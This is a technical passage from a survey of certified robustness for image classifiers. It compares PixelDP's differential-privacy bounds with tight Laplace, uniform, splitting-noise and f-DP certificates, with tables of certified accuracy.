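PixelDP's Gaussian certificate is therefore about three times too small. Much of this gap comes from its noise formula. At a radius of 0.48σ with ε = 1, the smallest valid δ is about 0.005, but the formula requires 0.143. Laplace noise has no δ, and its L1 certificate can be improved much less.

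### The worst classifier under Laplace noise

Teng, Lee and Yuan applied the hypothesis-testing approach to Laplace noise in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates* (2020). The likelihood ratio is easy to follow when the attacker raises a single value by s. Let z be the noisy value minus the original one. The ratio is then e^((|z| − |z − s|)/b), which has three parts:

- Below 0, the ratio is e^(−s/b) everywhere. The original input produces such values half the time.
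- Between 0 and s, the ratio rises from e^(−s/b) to e^(s/b).
- Above s, the ratio is e^(s/b) everywhere. The original input produces such values with probability ½e^(−s/b).

These two extremes are pure DP's limits, and the noise reaches them over wide ranges of values. If all of a rival label's votes come from values above s, its probability grows by the full factor e^(s/b), so PixelDP's upper bound for the runner-up can be exact.

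The top label's probability cannot fall as far as PixelDP's bound allows. In the running example, the top label wins 90% of the runs, but only half of the runs produce a value below 0. The worst classifier therefore has to give the top label not just every value below 0 but also those from 0 to 0.161, where the ratio is higher. It gives the runner-up every value above 0.230. This is the threshold classifier from the example.

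An attacker gains nothing by dividing the L1 budget among several values. Yang and colleagues prove that for independent noise of this kind the tight L1 radius is the point below which the noise on one value falls with probability p, where p is the top label's share of the votes and the rivals count as one label. For Laplace noise this gives

r = −b · ln(2(1 − p)).

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive the same formula in a different way and identify it as the radius that Teng and colleagues had derived. They find the lowest average on the altered input that any function with values between 0 and 1 can have if its average on the original input is the observed p. A Lagrange multiplier reduces this problem to a search over a single number. In general, such a search gives only a lower bound on the minimum, but they prove that here the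 bound equals the minimum, so the certificate is tight.

Their result also gives the top label's lowest possible average after an L1 change of size r:

- 1 − e^(r/b) · (1 − p), as long as this is at least one half;
- e^(−r/b) / (4(1 − p)), for larger changes.

Both expressions agree with the threshold classifier. At a distance of 0.2, the second gives 0.338, which is label A's share there.

Hong, Wang and Hong (2022) checked such formulas numerically in *UniCR*. Their program scales a candidate change to the largest size at which the scores still guarantee the prediction, then searches for the direction in which that size is smallest. For Laplace noise and L1 changes, the result closely follows Teng and colleagues' curve. This supports the formula but doesn't prove it, because the search could miss a smaller change. Hong and colleagues also call PixelDP's certificate loose because its curve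 lies far below their own. They describe PixelDP's noise as Gaussian in that passage, so the gap probably reflects the large Gaussian loss rather than the smaller Laplace one.

### The inequality PixelDP left out

Pure DP is enough to recover most of the missing radius. PixelDP applies Lemma 1 directly to the top label's score and concludes that the score can shrink by a factor of e^ε. But the lemma also applies to one minus that score, which likewise lies between 0 and 1. This complement can grow by at most the same factor:

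1 − pA(x′) ≤ e^ε · (1 − pA).

The top label's average on the altered input is therefore at least 1 − e^ε(1 − pA). The runner-up's average is still at most e^ε · pB. The top label wins if

1 − e^ε(1 − pA) > e^ε · pB,

which simplifies to e^ε(1 − pA + pB) < 1. With sensitivity 1, ε equals r/b, so the radius is

r = −b · ln(1 − pA + pB).

In the running example, this is −0.1 · ln(0.15), or 0.190, compared with PixelDP's 0.145 for the same noise, network and scores. *TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying classifiers against image transformations, contains the same formula for one-dimensional Laplace noise when pA is above one half and pB is below it.

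The two arguments give different limits on how fast the top label's average can fall. When the average is 0.9, PixelDP allows it to fall by 0.9/b per unit of L1 change. The complement is 0.1 and can grow by at most 0.1/b per unit, so the average can fall at most a ninth as fast as PixelDP allows.

Both arguments are valid, so a certifier may use whichever radius is larger. With two labels, the complement formula becomes −b · ln(2(1 − pA)), the tight radius of Teng and colleagues. With more labels, even the larger radius can be slightly below the limit, which is 0.196 in the example.

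The remaining gap closes if the certifier applies pure DP in many small steps instead of one large one. While the top label's average is above one half, the complement inequality is the stricter one. Once the average falls below one half, PixelDP's inequality is stricter. In the example, the top label needs an L1 change of at least 0.1 · ln 5, or 0.161, to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Over that distance the runner-up can rise from 0.05 to at most 0.25. The top label is then twice as high as the runner-up, and since the logarithms of their averages can approach each other at a rate of 2/b, the lead lasts for at least another 0.05 · ln 2, or 0.035. The total is 0.196. For any pA of at least one half, the same reasoning gives

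r = (b/2) · ln(1 / (4pB(1 − pA))).

The lower limits on the top label's average show where each argument runs out:

| L1 size of the change | Top label, PixelDP | Top label, complement | Top label, small steps | Highest possible rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.546 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.331 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.136 |
| 0.145 | **0.212** | 0.576 | 0.576 | **0.212** |
| 0.161 | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
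| 0.190 | 0.135 | **0.333** | 0.375 | **0.333** |
| 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.293 | **0.354** | **0.354** |

This proof uses only pure DP, and the threshold classifier shows that no larger radius is possible. PixelDP's L1 bound is therefore loose because of how PixelDP combines its inequalities, not because it relies on differential privacy.

Yang and colleagues use a general method that considers the input's movement in small steps. They calculate the fastest rate at which any event's probability can grow as the input moves, then add up the distance needed to raise the rival labels' combined probability from 1 − p to one half. For Laplace noise, when an event's probability u is at most one half, it can grow by at most u/b per unit of L1 distance. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) applies this rate to methods that return a set of plausible labels rather than a single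 label. There, the rate implies that raising a probability from β to a higher value β′ takes an L1 change of at least b · ln(β′/β).

### When the difference matters

Subtracting PixelDP's radius from the tight one leaves

(b/2) · ln(1 / (4pA(1 − pA))),

which depends only on the noise and the top label's score. It is zero when pA is one half and grows without limit as pA approaches 1. In the running example it is 0.051.

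With two labels, pB equals 1 − pA, and the comparison for b = 0.1 is:

| Top label's average | PixelDP radius | Tight radius | Tight divided by PixelDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.161 | 1.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.230 | 0.391 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 0.345 | 0.621 | 1.80 |
| 0.999999 | 0.691 | 1.312 | 1.90 |

The ratio approaches 2 because PixelDP applies the factor e^ε twice, once to the fall in the top label's probability and once to the rise in the rival's. With two labels, these are the same event, and for a very confident prediction the tight proof applies the factor only once. When the top label's probability is near one half, the two labels are almost equally likely and each probability can change by nearly the full factor, so applying it twice is nearly correct.

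The ratio grows slowly, and sampling limits how large it can get. Even if 100,000 runs all agree, the lower bound on the top label's share is only 0.99993 at a failure probability of 0.001. The tight radius is then 1.86 times PixelDP's. For the earlier example of 300 unanimous votes, the tight bound raises the certified radius from 0.195 to about 0.32.

The tight proof can certify a given radius for less confident predictions than PixelDP can. With two labels, certifying a radius of 3b requires the runner-up label to appear in fewer than one run in 404 under PixelDP's bound, compared with fewer than one in 40 under the tight bound.

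With more than two labels, the result also depends on how the certifier handles the runner-up. Yang and colleagues note that earlier papers state their guarantees in terms of pA and pB, but that the implementations usually set pB to 1 − pA. This treats all the rivals as one label and saves estimating the runner-up separately. It can cost a great deal when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. For b = 0.1 the radii are:

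| pA | pB | PixelDP | Complement | Tight for both scores | Two-label form, using pA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.264 | 0.420 | 0.426 | 0.391 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.161 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.080 | none |

For scores of 0.7 and 0.05, PixelDP's radius is more than twice that of the two-label form. When the top score is one half or less, the two-label form certifies nothing, while PixelDP's formula is tight for the two scores if there are enough other labels to share the remaining votes. The two-label form is tight for the information it uses, but PixelDP's older formula can certify a larger radius when it has a separate estimate of the runner-up's score.

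### Certified accuracy with the two bounds

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares the two Laplace certificates side by side. The figures below are certified accuracies for networks trained with noise. The last line for each dataset comes from Yang and colleagues, who had tested the Teng certificate six years earlier:

| Dataset and certificate | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 | r = 3.0 |
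|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PixelDP | 55.7% | 33.2% | 21.6% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Teng | 60.4% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Teng (Yang and colleagues) | 61% | 39% | 24% | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| ImageNet, PixelDP | 42.8% | 39.5% | 34.2% | 22.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| ImageNet, Teng | 47.1% | 39.7% | 31.6% | 26.5% | 23.0% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet, Teng (Yang and colleagues) | 48% | 40% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 19% |

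The Teng certificate leads PixelDP by 4.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, and by 4.3 points on ImageNet. But PixelDP leads by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 and by 2.6 points on ImageNet at 1.5. The Teng formula is tight, so it could never certify fewer images than PixelDP's if both used the same network, noise and pair of scores.

The two-label form is one possible explanation for the reversal. The Laplace-Bridged paper follows Yang and colleagues in computing its own L1 radii, and its figures for the Teng certificate are within about a point of theirs, so its Teng rows may use pA alone. If its PixelDP rows use a separate estimate of the runner-up, PixelDP can certify a larger radius on images whose remaining votes are spread over many labels. That would fit the larger reversal on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels to CIFAR-10's ten. But the paper's discussion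 of the results does not explain the reversal, and Yang and colleagues report no PixelDP figures to compare.

The rows may also come from different networks or noise levels. The table omits the noise scale and the number of runs, and another of its rows suggests that the set-up changed between radii. For uniform noise on CIFAR-10 without noise training, certified accuracy is 10.2% at a radius of 0.5, 10.4% at 1.0, 9.2% at 1.5 and 10.6% at 2.0. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius in a single evaluation, and picking the best of several networks at each radius would not make it rise either.

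The lead of 4 to 5 points at a radius of 0.5 is therefore only a rough estimate of what the tighter proof adds. To isolate the proof's effect, one can calculate both radii from the same stored vote counts, without new training or extra noisy runs.

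## Which noise now gives the best L1 certificates?

With Laplace noise, even a tight proof certifies an L1 radius of only 0.196 in the running example (b = 0.1, pA = 0.9, pB = 0.05, sensitivity 1). Certifying a larger radius at the same scores requires a different noise distribution. The strongest alternatives start from uniform noise, which adds an independent number to each input value, with all numbers between −λ and λ equally likely.

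### Overlapping cubes

Under uniform noise, the noisy copies of an image fill a cube around it with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker changes the image, the cube moves with it. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, derived a certificate from the overlap between the old cube and the new one. Inside the overlap, both images produce every noisy copy with the same density, so these copies contribute equally to both images' average scores. The scores can differ only because of copies outside the overlap.

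If the attacker changes value i by αᵢ, the overlap is a share of each cube equal to the product, over all values, of

1 − |αᵢ|/(2λ).

Moving a single value by r leaves an overlap of 1 − r/(2λ). Dividing the same r among several values leaves slightly more, so the attacker does best by changing one value. An L1 change of size r can therefore alter any label's average score by at most r/(2λ). The top label may lose that much while a rival gains it, so the certified radius is

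r = λ(pA − pB).

Lee and colleagues gave the version that uses only the top label's share, λ(2pA − 1). *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, proves the general version.

PixelDP's Proposition 1 gives the same formula. Under uniform noise, an L1 change of size L changes any event's probability by at most L/(2λ), so the noise satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = 0 and δ = L/(2λ). The condition pA > e^(2ε) · pB + (1 + e^ε)δ then becomes pA > pB + L/λ, which holds for every L below λ(pA − pB). Laplace noise, by contrast, satisfies DP with ε > 0 and δ = 0.

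A fair comparison uses uniform and Laplace noise with the same standard deviation, because the shape of the noise hardly affects a network's accuracy. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of λ/√3, so it matches the running example's 0.141 at λ = 0.245. The uniform radius is then 0.245 × 0.85, or 0.208, compared with 0.145 from PixelDP's Laplace proof and 0.196 from the tight Laplace proof.

No proof that uses only the two scores can improve on 0.208. Suppose the attacker moves one value by that amount. The new cube misses 42.5% of the old one and covers an equal volume outside it. If the classifier assigns the top label throughout the missed region and the runner-up throughout the newly covered one, the top label's score falls from 0.9 to 0.475 and the runner-up's rises from 0.05 to 0.475. Proposition 1, which is loose for Laplace noise, is therefore tight for uniform noise.

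The tight Gaussian radius, 1.46 times the standard deviation, also holds for L1 changes, because an L1 size is never below the L2 size. It comes to 0.207, almost the same as for uniform noise. The order depends on how confident the classifier is. These calculated radii are for two labels, with a standard deviation of 0.141 throughout:

| Top label's average | Uniform | Gaussian, tight | Laplace, tight | Laplace, PixelDP |
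|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.055 |
| 0.9 | 0.196 | 0.181 | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| 0.99 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| 0.999 | 0.244 | 0.437 | 0.621 | 0.345 |

Above a top score of about 0.943, the tight Laplace certificate gives a larger radius than the uniform one. The uniform radius cannot exceed λ, however confident the classifier, because changing one input value by λ moves half of the noise cube outside its original region. The Laplace and Gaussian radii have no upper limit.

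*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, treats Gaussian smoothing as another such limit. Gaussian noise limits how fast Φ⁻¹ of a score can change, and Laplace noise limits how fast the logarithm of the score can change. On either of those scales, going from 0.99 to 0.999 is a large step. Uniform noise limits how fast the score itself can change, and on that scale the same step is only 0.009.

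### Why uniform noise wins in practice

Lee and colleagues presented uniform noise as a warm-up example and called its radius inadequate because it cannot exceed λ. Adding more noise raises that limit, though, and the networks that certify large radii do use a lot of noise. Their top scores are then often in the range where uniform noise has the advantage.

At a radius of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, uniform noise certifies every image whose top label wins at least 78.9% of the runs, while Laplace noise requires 87.8%. At a standard deviation of 0.6, Laplace noise requires less, 95.3% compared with 98.1% for uniform noise. Levine and Feizi tried 15 noise levels on CIFAR-10, and uniform noise with ordinary noisy training did best at this radius with a standard deviation of 1.0. At a radius of 4.0, the best standard deviation was 3.5, the highest they tried. At that level, uniform noise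 requires 83.0% of the runs and Laplace noise 90.1%.

Yang and colleagues gave a geometric reason for preferring a cube. If the noise is uniform over a shape, a small shift moves part of the shape outside its original position, and the size of that part is proportional to the shadow the shape casts in the direction of the shift. An L1 attacker's worst shifts run along the axes, so the best shape has small shadows in those directions. Among two-dimensional shapes of area 1, a square has a shadow of length 1 along each axis, a circle 1.13, and a diamond standing on its corner 1.41. The diamond has the longest shadow, even though it is the L1 ball and might seem the natural match for an L1 attacker.

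Yang and colleagues proved that in any number of dimensions, no other shape of the same volume has a lower worst-case rate than the cube. The best shape for each norm is called its Wulff crystal, which is a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. They extended the result to noise that is not uniform, but only for inputs that the classifier barely gets right, with a top score just above one half. The extended result doesn't cover confident predictions, and the ranking of the distributions changes for those in the table above.

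They also tested noise whose density falls off outwards in cubic layers, such as a density proportional to e^(−‖x‖∞/s), where ‖x‖∞ is the L∞ norm of the noise and s is its scale. These distributions matched uniform noise but did not beat it. For an input with d values, the L∞ norm of this example noise averages ds and typically varies by about 1/√d of that average, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image. The noise is therefore close to uniform noise with λ = ds, and Yang and colleagues derive the certificate 2ds(pA − 1/2) for it, which is the uniform formula with that λ.

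Their measured accuracies are below. Each figure is the best certified accuracy over a range of noise levels, with the usual 100,000 runs per image:

| Dataset and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
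| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

The Laplace rows use Teng's tight certificate, so the advantage of uniform noise is not due to a loose proof for Laplace noise. At a radius of 1.0, uniform noise leads by 9 percentage points on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. Stability training, which penalizes a network for treating clean and noisy copies of an image differently, adds a gain of about the same size at large radii. Yang and colleagues report no Laplace results with stability training, so only the uniform rows without it isolate the effect of the noise. Levine and Feizi later repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with uniform noise and came within 1.5 points of every published figure.

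### Splitting the range instead of adding to it

Levine and Feizi's method keeps the formula r = λ(pA − pB) but removes the sampling error. It adds nothing to the pixel values. For a value x between 0 and 1, and λ of at least 0.5, it works as follows:

1. Draw a split point s uniformly from between 0 and 2λ.
2. If s is below 1, cut the range from 0 to 1 at s. The network receives the midpoint of the piece that contains x.
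3. If s is 1 or more, leave the range whole. The network receives 0.5 whatever x is.

With s = 0.6, for example, a value of 0.2 becomes 0.3 and a value of 0.7 becomes 0.8. With s = 1.2, both become 0.5. For λ below 0.5, the cuts repeat at intervals of 2λ, so they split the range into several pieces.

Two values x and x′ produce different results only if the split point lands between them, which has probability |x − x′|/(2λ). For a whole image, the probability that at least one value comes out differently is at most the sum of these probabilities, or ‖α‖₁/(2λ). Otherwise, the network receives the same input and gives the same scores, so no average score can change by more than ‖α‖₁/(2λ), the same limit as for uniform noise.

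This argument only adds probabilities, and a sum of probabilities limits the chance of at least one event even when the events are linked, so the split points of different pixels may depend on each other in any way. With ordinary uniform noise, the guarantee can fail if the noise in different pixels is dependent. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels and λ = 0.5, where both pixels receive the same random number. The classifier checks whether the first noisy pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Subtraction cancels the shared noise, so the average score is 1 for the image (0.8, 0.2) and 0 for (0.6, 0.4), although an L1 change of 0.4 should alter the score by at most 0.4.

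Splitting noise can be linked across pixels, so a single random number is enough for the whole image. The designer draws an offset for each pixel once and stores it with the classifier. At prediction time, each pixel's split point is the shared random number plus its offset, wrapped around at 2λ. If all the offsets were zero, a large λ would often turn every pixel into 0.5 at once, leaving no image content to classify.

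Image files also store brightness in steps of 1/255, so all that matters about a split is which two neighbouring levels it falls between. This leaves 2λ × 255 possible cases. The classifier can run every one and calculate the average scores exactly, so the certificate has no failure probability. At a standard deviation of 3.5 (λ = 6.06), this takes 3,091 runs, compared with 100,000 in Yang and colleagues' procedure. Levine and Feizi measured 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44. In the running example, 124 runs would be enough. The certificate then covers only altered images whose values are also multiples of 1/255, which includes any image an attacker saves in an ordinary file.

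They call the method Deterministic Smoothing with Splitting Noise (DSSN). Its certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, next to their own repeat of the uniform-noise experiments, are:

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.5% | 58.4% | 43.2% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
| Uniform with stability training | 71.1% | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| DSSN | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
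| DSSN with stability training | 71.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

Each figure is again the best among several networks. One DSSN network, trained at a standard deviation of 3.5 without stability training, produced both the 42.7% at radius 3.0 and the 33.6% at 4.0. It labels 65.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.5% for the network that produced the 72.3% at radius 0.5.

Levine and Feizi separated two sources of the gain by also testing splitting noise with independent random splits. At medium noise levels, this version did about as well as uniform noise and only the deterministic version did better, so the gain there comes from computing averages exactly, which also allows certificates for images whose top score is one half or less. At high noise levels, most of the gain comes from the kind of noisy image the network receives. At a standard deviation of 3.5, about 92%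 of the values in any one run carry no information about the original pixel. Uniform noise spreads these values over a range from about −5 to 6, and the network has to learn to ignore them, whereas splitting noise sets them all to 0.5. Adding a trained denoising step in front of the uniform-noise network did not close the gap. At the lowest noise level tested, the methods were nearly equal.

DSSN also led at all three noise levels tested on ImageNet. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Threat Models* (2022) describes it as the only deterministic norm-based certificate that works at ImageNet scale.

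### Using the limits of the pixel range

The uniform-noise proof assumes that an attacker may change one pixel value by any amount. Real pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and anyone can detect an image that breaks this rule. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voráček and Hein (2023) derived new certification formulas that use this limit. They report significantly larger L1 certificates for the same classifiers and noise, without retraining.

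Such a gain can come from the limit on how far each value in an image can move. With independent uniform noise at λ = 6.06, an L1 change of 4 to a single value would leave the cubes with an overlap of 67.0%. In a real image, each value can move by at most 1, so the attacker has to change at least four values, and the overlap is at least 70.9%. The top label therefore needs 79.1% of the votes, instead of 83.0%, to certify a radius of 4. The radius for a label with exactly 83.0% rises from 4.0 to 4.66, and the ceiling for a perfectly confident classifier rises from 6.06 to 8.05.

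The gain disappears at small radii. In the running example the radius is 0.208, and every pixel has room to move that far in at least one direction, so the attacker can still concentrate the whole change on one value. The calculation also assumes independent noise, so it does not apply to DSSN. An attacker who knows DSSN's stored offsets may find four pixels whose split points never land in the altered stretches at the same time. The probabilities then add up in full, as if one value had moved by 4.

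### The highest figures, and extra training data

DSSN has the highest certified accuracy in these comparisons among networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Yang and colleagues also trained uniform-noise networks with images from other datasets. These networks reached 74% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 72.3% for DSSN, and matched DSSN at 1.0. At radii of 1.5 and above, DSSN was one to four percentage points higher. Levine and Feizi did not try extra data, which might well help DSSN too.

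The much higher L1 figures in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* are estimates, not certificates. The paper also omits DSSN from its comparison, although DSSN's 42.7% at a radius of 3.0 is well above the best earlier result the paper lists.

### What attacks add

Certified accuracy can be compared with accuracy under attack only for the same network and attack budget. At an L1 budget of 4.0, the DSSN network with a standard deviation of 3.5 has a certified accuracy of 33.6%. This budget allows an attacker to raise four colour values from zero to full brightness, or to change all 3,072 by an average of a third of a brightness step. Without any attack, the network classifies 65.4% of images correctly, so its true accuracy at that budget is between 33.6% and 65.4%. Testing it with a strong L1 attack could lower the upper bound.

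Croce and Hein developed such an attack, L1-APGD, in *Mind the Box*. It is an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and then returns it to the permitted set. For L1 attacks on images, that set is the part of the L1 ball inside the pixel range. An attack that ignores the pixel range can waste its budget. For example, a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, even if the attack assigns it a change of 1. Croce and Hein showed that projecting exactly onto the permitted set is feasible and makes the attack stronger. Tests with L1-APGD showed that earlier work had overestimated the L1 robustness of its classifiers. Training on L1-APGD's attacks also produced a classifier with the best L1 robustness of the time, as measured by attacks.

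With DSSN, a tiny change to a pixel almost never moves it across a split point, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero nearly everywhere, and L1-APGD applied directly would have no direction to follow. Its failure would therefore not show that the network's accuracy at a budget of 4.0 is near 65.4%. Croce and Hein's combined test, L1-AutoAttack, also includes an L1 version of Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

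## What does the privacy view add once tighter proofs exist?

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the tight radius for Gaussian noise without using differential privacy. A newer form of differential privacy gives the same radius and also has rules for combining several noisy computations. Researchers have used these rules to certify classifiers that adapt to each input image.

### Two kinds of error

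*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes privacy through an observer who sees one noisy output and guesses whether the input was x or x′. Guessing x′ when the input was x is a false alarm, and guessing x when it was x′ is a miss. The trade-off function f gives the lowest miss rate that any guessing rule can reach at each false-alarm rate a. A computation is f-DP if, for any two neighbouring inputs, no rule with false-alarm rate a has a miss rate below f(a).

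If the output reveals nothing, f(a) = 1 − a, so an observer with 5% false alarms misses 95% of the time. (ε, δ)-DP is the special case in which f consists of straight lines:

f(a) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε · a, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − a)).

Gaussian DP is another special case, with a single parameter μ. It requires the guess to be at least as hard as telling a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 from a draw with mean μ, when both have standard deviation 1. Its trade-off function is

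G(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = r/σ for L2 changes up to size r, and this is the smallest valid μ. At μ = 1, an observer who tries to detect such a change from the noisy image, with a 5% false alarm rate, misses it at least 74% of the time. At μ = 6, the false alarm and miss rates can both be as low as 0.001.

### The tight radius from a privacy argument

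*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derives a robustness certificate from f-DP. Mathias Lécuyer, PixelDP's first author, is a co-author. The proof uses the classifier's label as the observer's evidence.

Suppose the observer guesses x′ whenever the label is not the top one. The false-alarm rate is 1 − pA. The miss rate is the top label's share of runs on the altered image, so that share is at least f(1 − pA). If the observer instead guesses x′ whenever one particular rival appears, the false-alarm rate is at most pB, and the rival's share on the altered image is at most 1 − f(pB). The prediction is therefore safe if

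f(1 − pA) > 1 − f(pB).

Putting in the Gaussian trade-off function and solving for r gives exactly the tight radius from the Neyman–Pearson proof. PixelDP's Gaussian certificate was loose because of its (ε, δ) accounting. For scores of 0.9 and 0.05, a calculation separates the losses:

| Accounting for Gaussian noise | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| PixelDP's noise formula and condition | 0.48σ |
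| Same condition, with the smallest valid δ | 1.13σ |
| Also with the complement inequality for the top label | 1.44σ |
| Gaussian DP | 1.46σ |

Even the last row does not strictly need a new definition. Dong and colleagues prove that an f-DP guarantee is equivalent to a collection of (ε, δ) guarantees, and Gaussian noise satisfies every guarantee in its collection at once. In this example, the pair ε = 0.80 and δ = 0.35 gives the exact limit for the top label, and the pair ε = 1.34 and δ = 0.24 gives it for the runner-up, whereas PixelDP used one pair for both.

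In the running example, f-DP does not increase the radius of 0.196 for a single step of Laplace noise. Dong and colleagues show that applying pure DP in ever smaller steps leads to the trade-off function of two shifted Laplace distributions. This is the same small-steps argument used earlier to derive 0.196. The radius for uniform noise also stays at 0.208.

### Several noisy steps under one guarantee

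The advantage of the privacy view appears when a classifier looks at the image more than once. Suppose it takes several noisy measurements, decides what to measure next from the earlier results, and uses all of them to pick a label. Under Gaussian DP, the whole sequence has μ² = μ₁² + μ₂² + … . Since each μᵢ is r/σᵢ, the sequence has the same certificate as one measurement with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … .

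Two steps with noise √2 · σ each therefore certify as much as one step with noise σ. Averaging two independent noisy copies of the image would also reduce the noise from √2 · σ to σ, so choosing the second measurement adaptively does not weaken the guarantee. The rule requires the designer to fix each step's guarantee in advance, but the computation inside a step may depend on earlier outputs. The rule covers only the steps that feed into one label. The thousands of repeated runs that estimate the average scores do not use up the budget, for the same reason as in PixelDP.

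Adapting to each image could increase the certified radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which proposes another way to vary the noise for L2 certificates, finds that the noise level with the largest radius varies substantially across CIFAR-10 images. But a defender cannot just pick the best noise level for each image, because an attacker's change to the image could also change that choice, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out. Lyu and colleagues consider the test-time version of UniCR unsound for this reason. Their own method bases its choices only on noisy outputs, whose privacy loss the guarantee already includes.

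### Masking the irrelevant part of an image

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing (ARS) defends against L∞ attacks in two steps. It first adds noise to the whole image, and a small network uses the noisy image to make a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

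The mask reduces the noise the second step needs. If an attacker changes each of d values by at most r, the L2 size of the change can reach r√d. After masking, it is at most r times the L2 norm of the mask. A mask that keeps a quarter of the image halves this limit, so the second step needs only half the noise. With the budget split evenly, the noise is √2 · σ in the first step and 0.71σ in the second, and the average has noise of 0.63σ on the pixels the mask keeps. If the mask keeps everything, the average has noise σ, so the method loses nothing.

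Lyu and colleagues first tested ARS on a task built to suit it. They placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. At σ = 1.0 with no background, ARS was 49.3% accurate, against 48.0% for standard Gaussian smoothing. On backgrounds of 96 by 96 pixels, it reached 56.3%, 15 percentage points above the next-best method. Its accuracy rose because the mask could discard more of the larger image. But for given scores, the L∞ radius was a third as large, because it shrinks with √d.

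These figures come from 200 test images and three training runs, so the small differences mean little. The paper gives two accuracies for ARS at σ = 0.5 on 64 by 64 backgrounds, 69.9% in the main text and 65.4% in the appendix. ARS leads the best other method in that setting by 6.9 points using the main text's figures, but by 1.4 points using the appendix's.

A more natural test used CelebA, a set of face photographs, and asked whether the mouth was slightly open. Random cropping meant that the mouth could be almost anywhere in the image:

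| Noise σ | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, ARS | L∞ radius | Certified accuracy, standard | Certified accuracy, ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94.3% | 97.0% | 0.002 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 0.004 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| 1.0 | 83.3% | 91.0% | 0.008 | 21.3% | 49.3% |

The radii correspond to about half, one and two brightness steps per value. The gains were far smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the relevant object often fills much of the picture. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. At σ = 0.25, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 66.5% to 65.7%. Certifying a 32 by 32 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for standard smoothing.

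### Guiding a diffusion model within a budget

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from two steps to many. The method, ADDS, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. At each step the model predicts the finished image. ADDS moves this prediction 80% or 90% of the way towards the real image, mixes it with the current noisy picture and adds fresh noise. Each guided step is therefore a noisy measurement of the real image.

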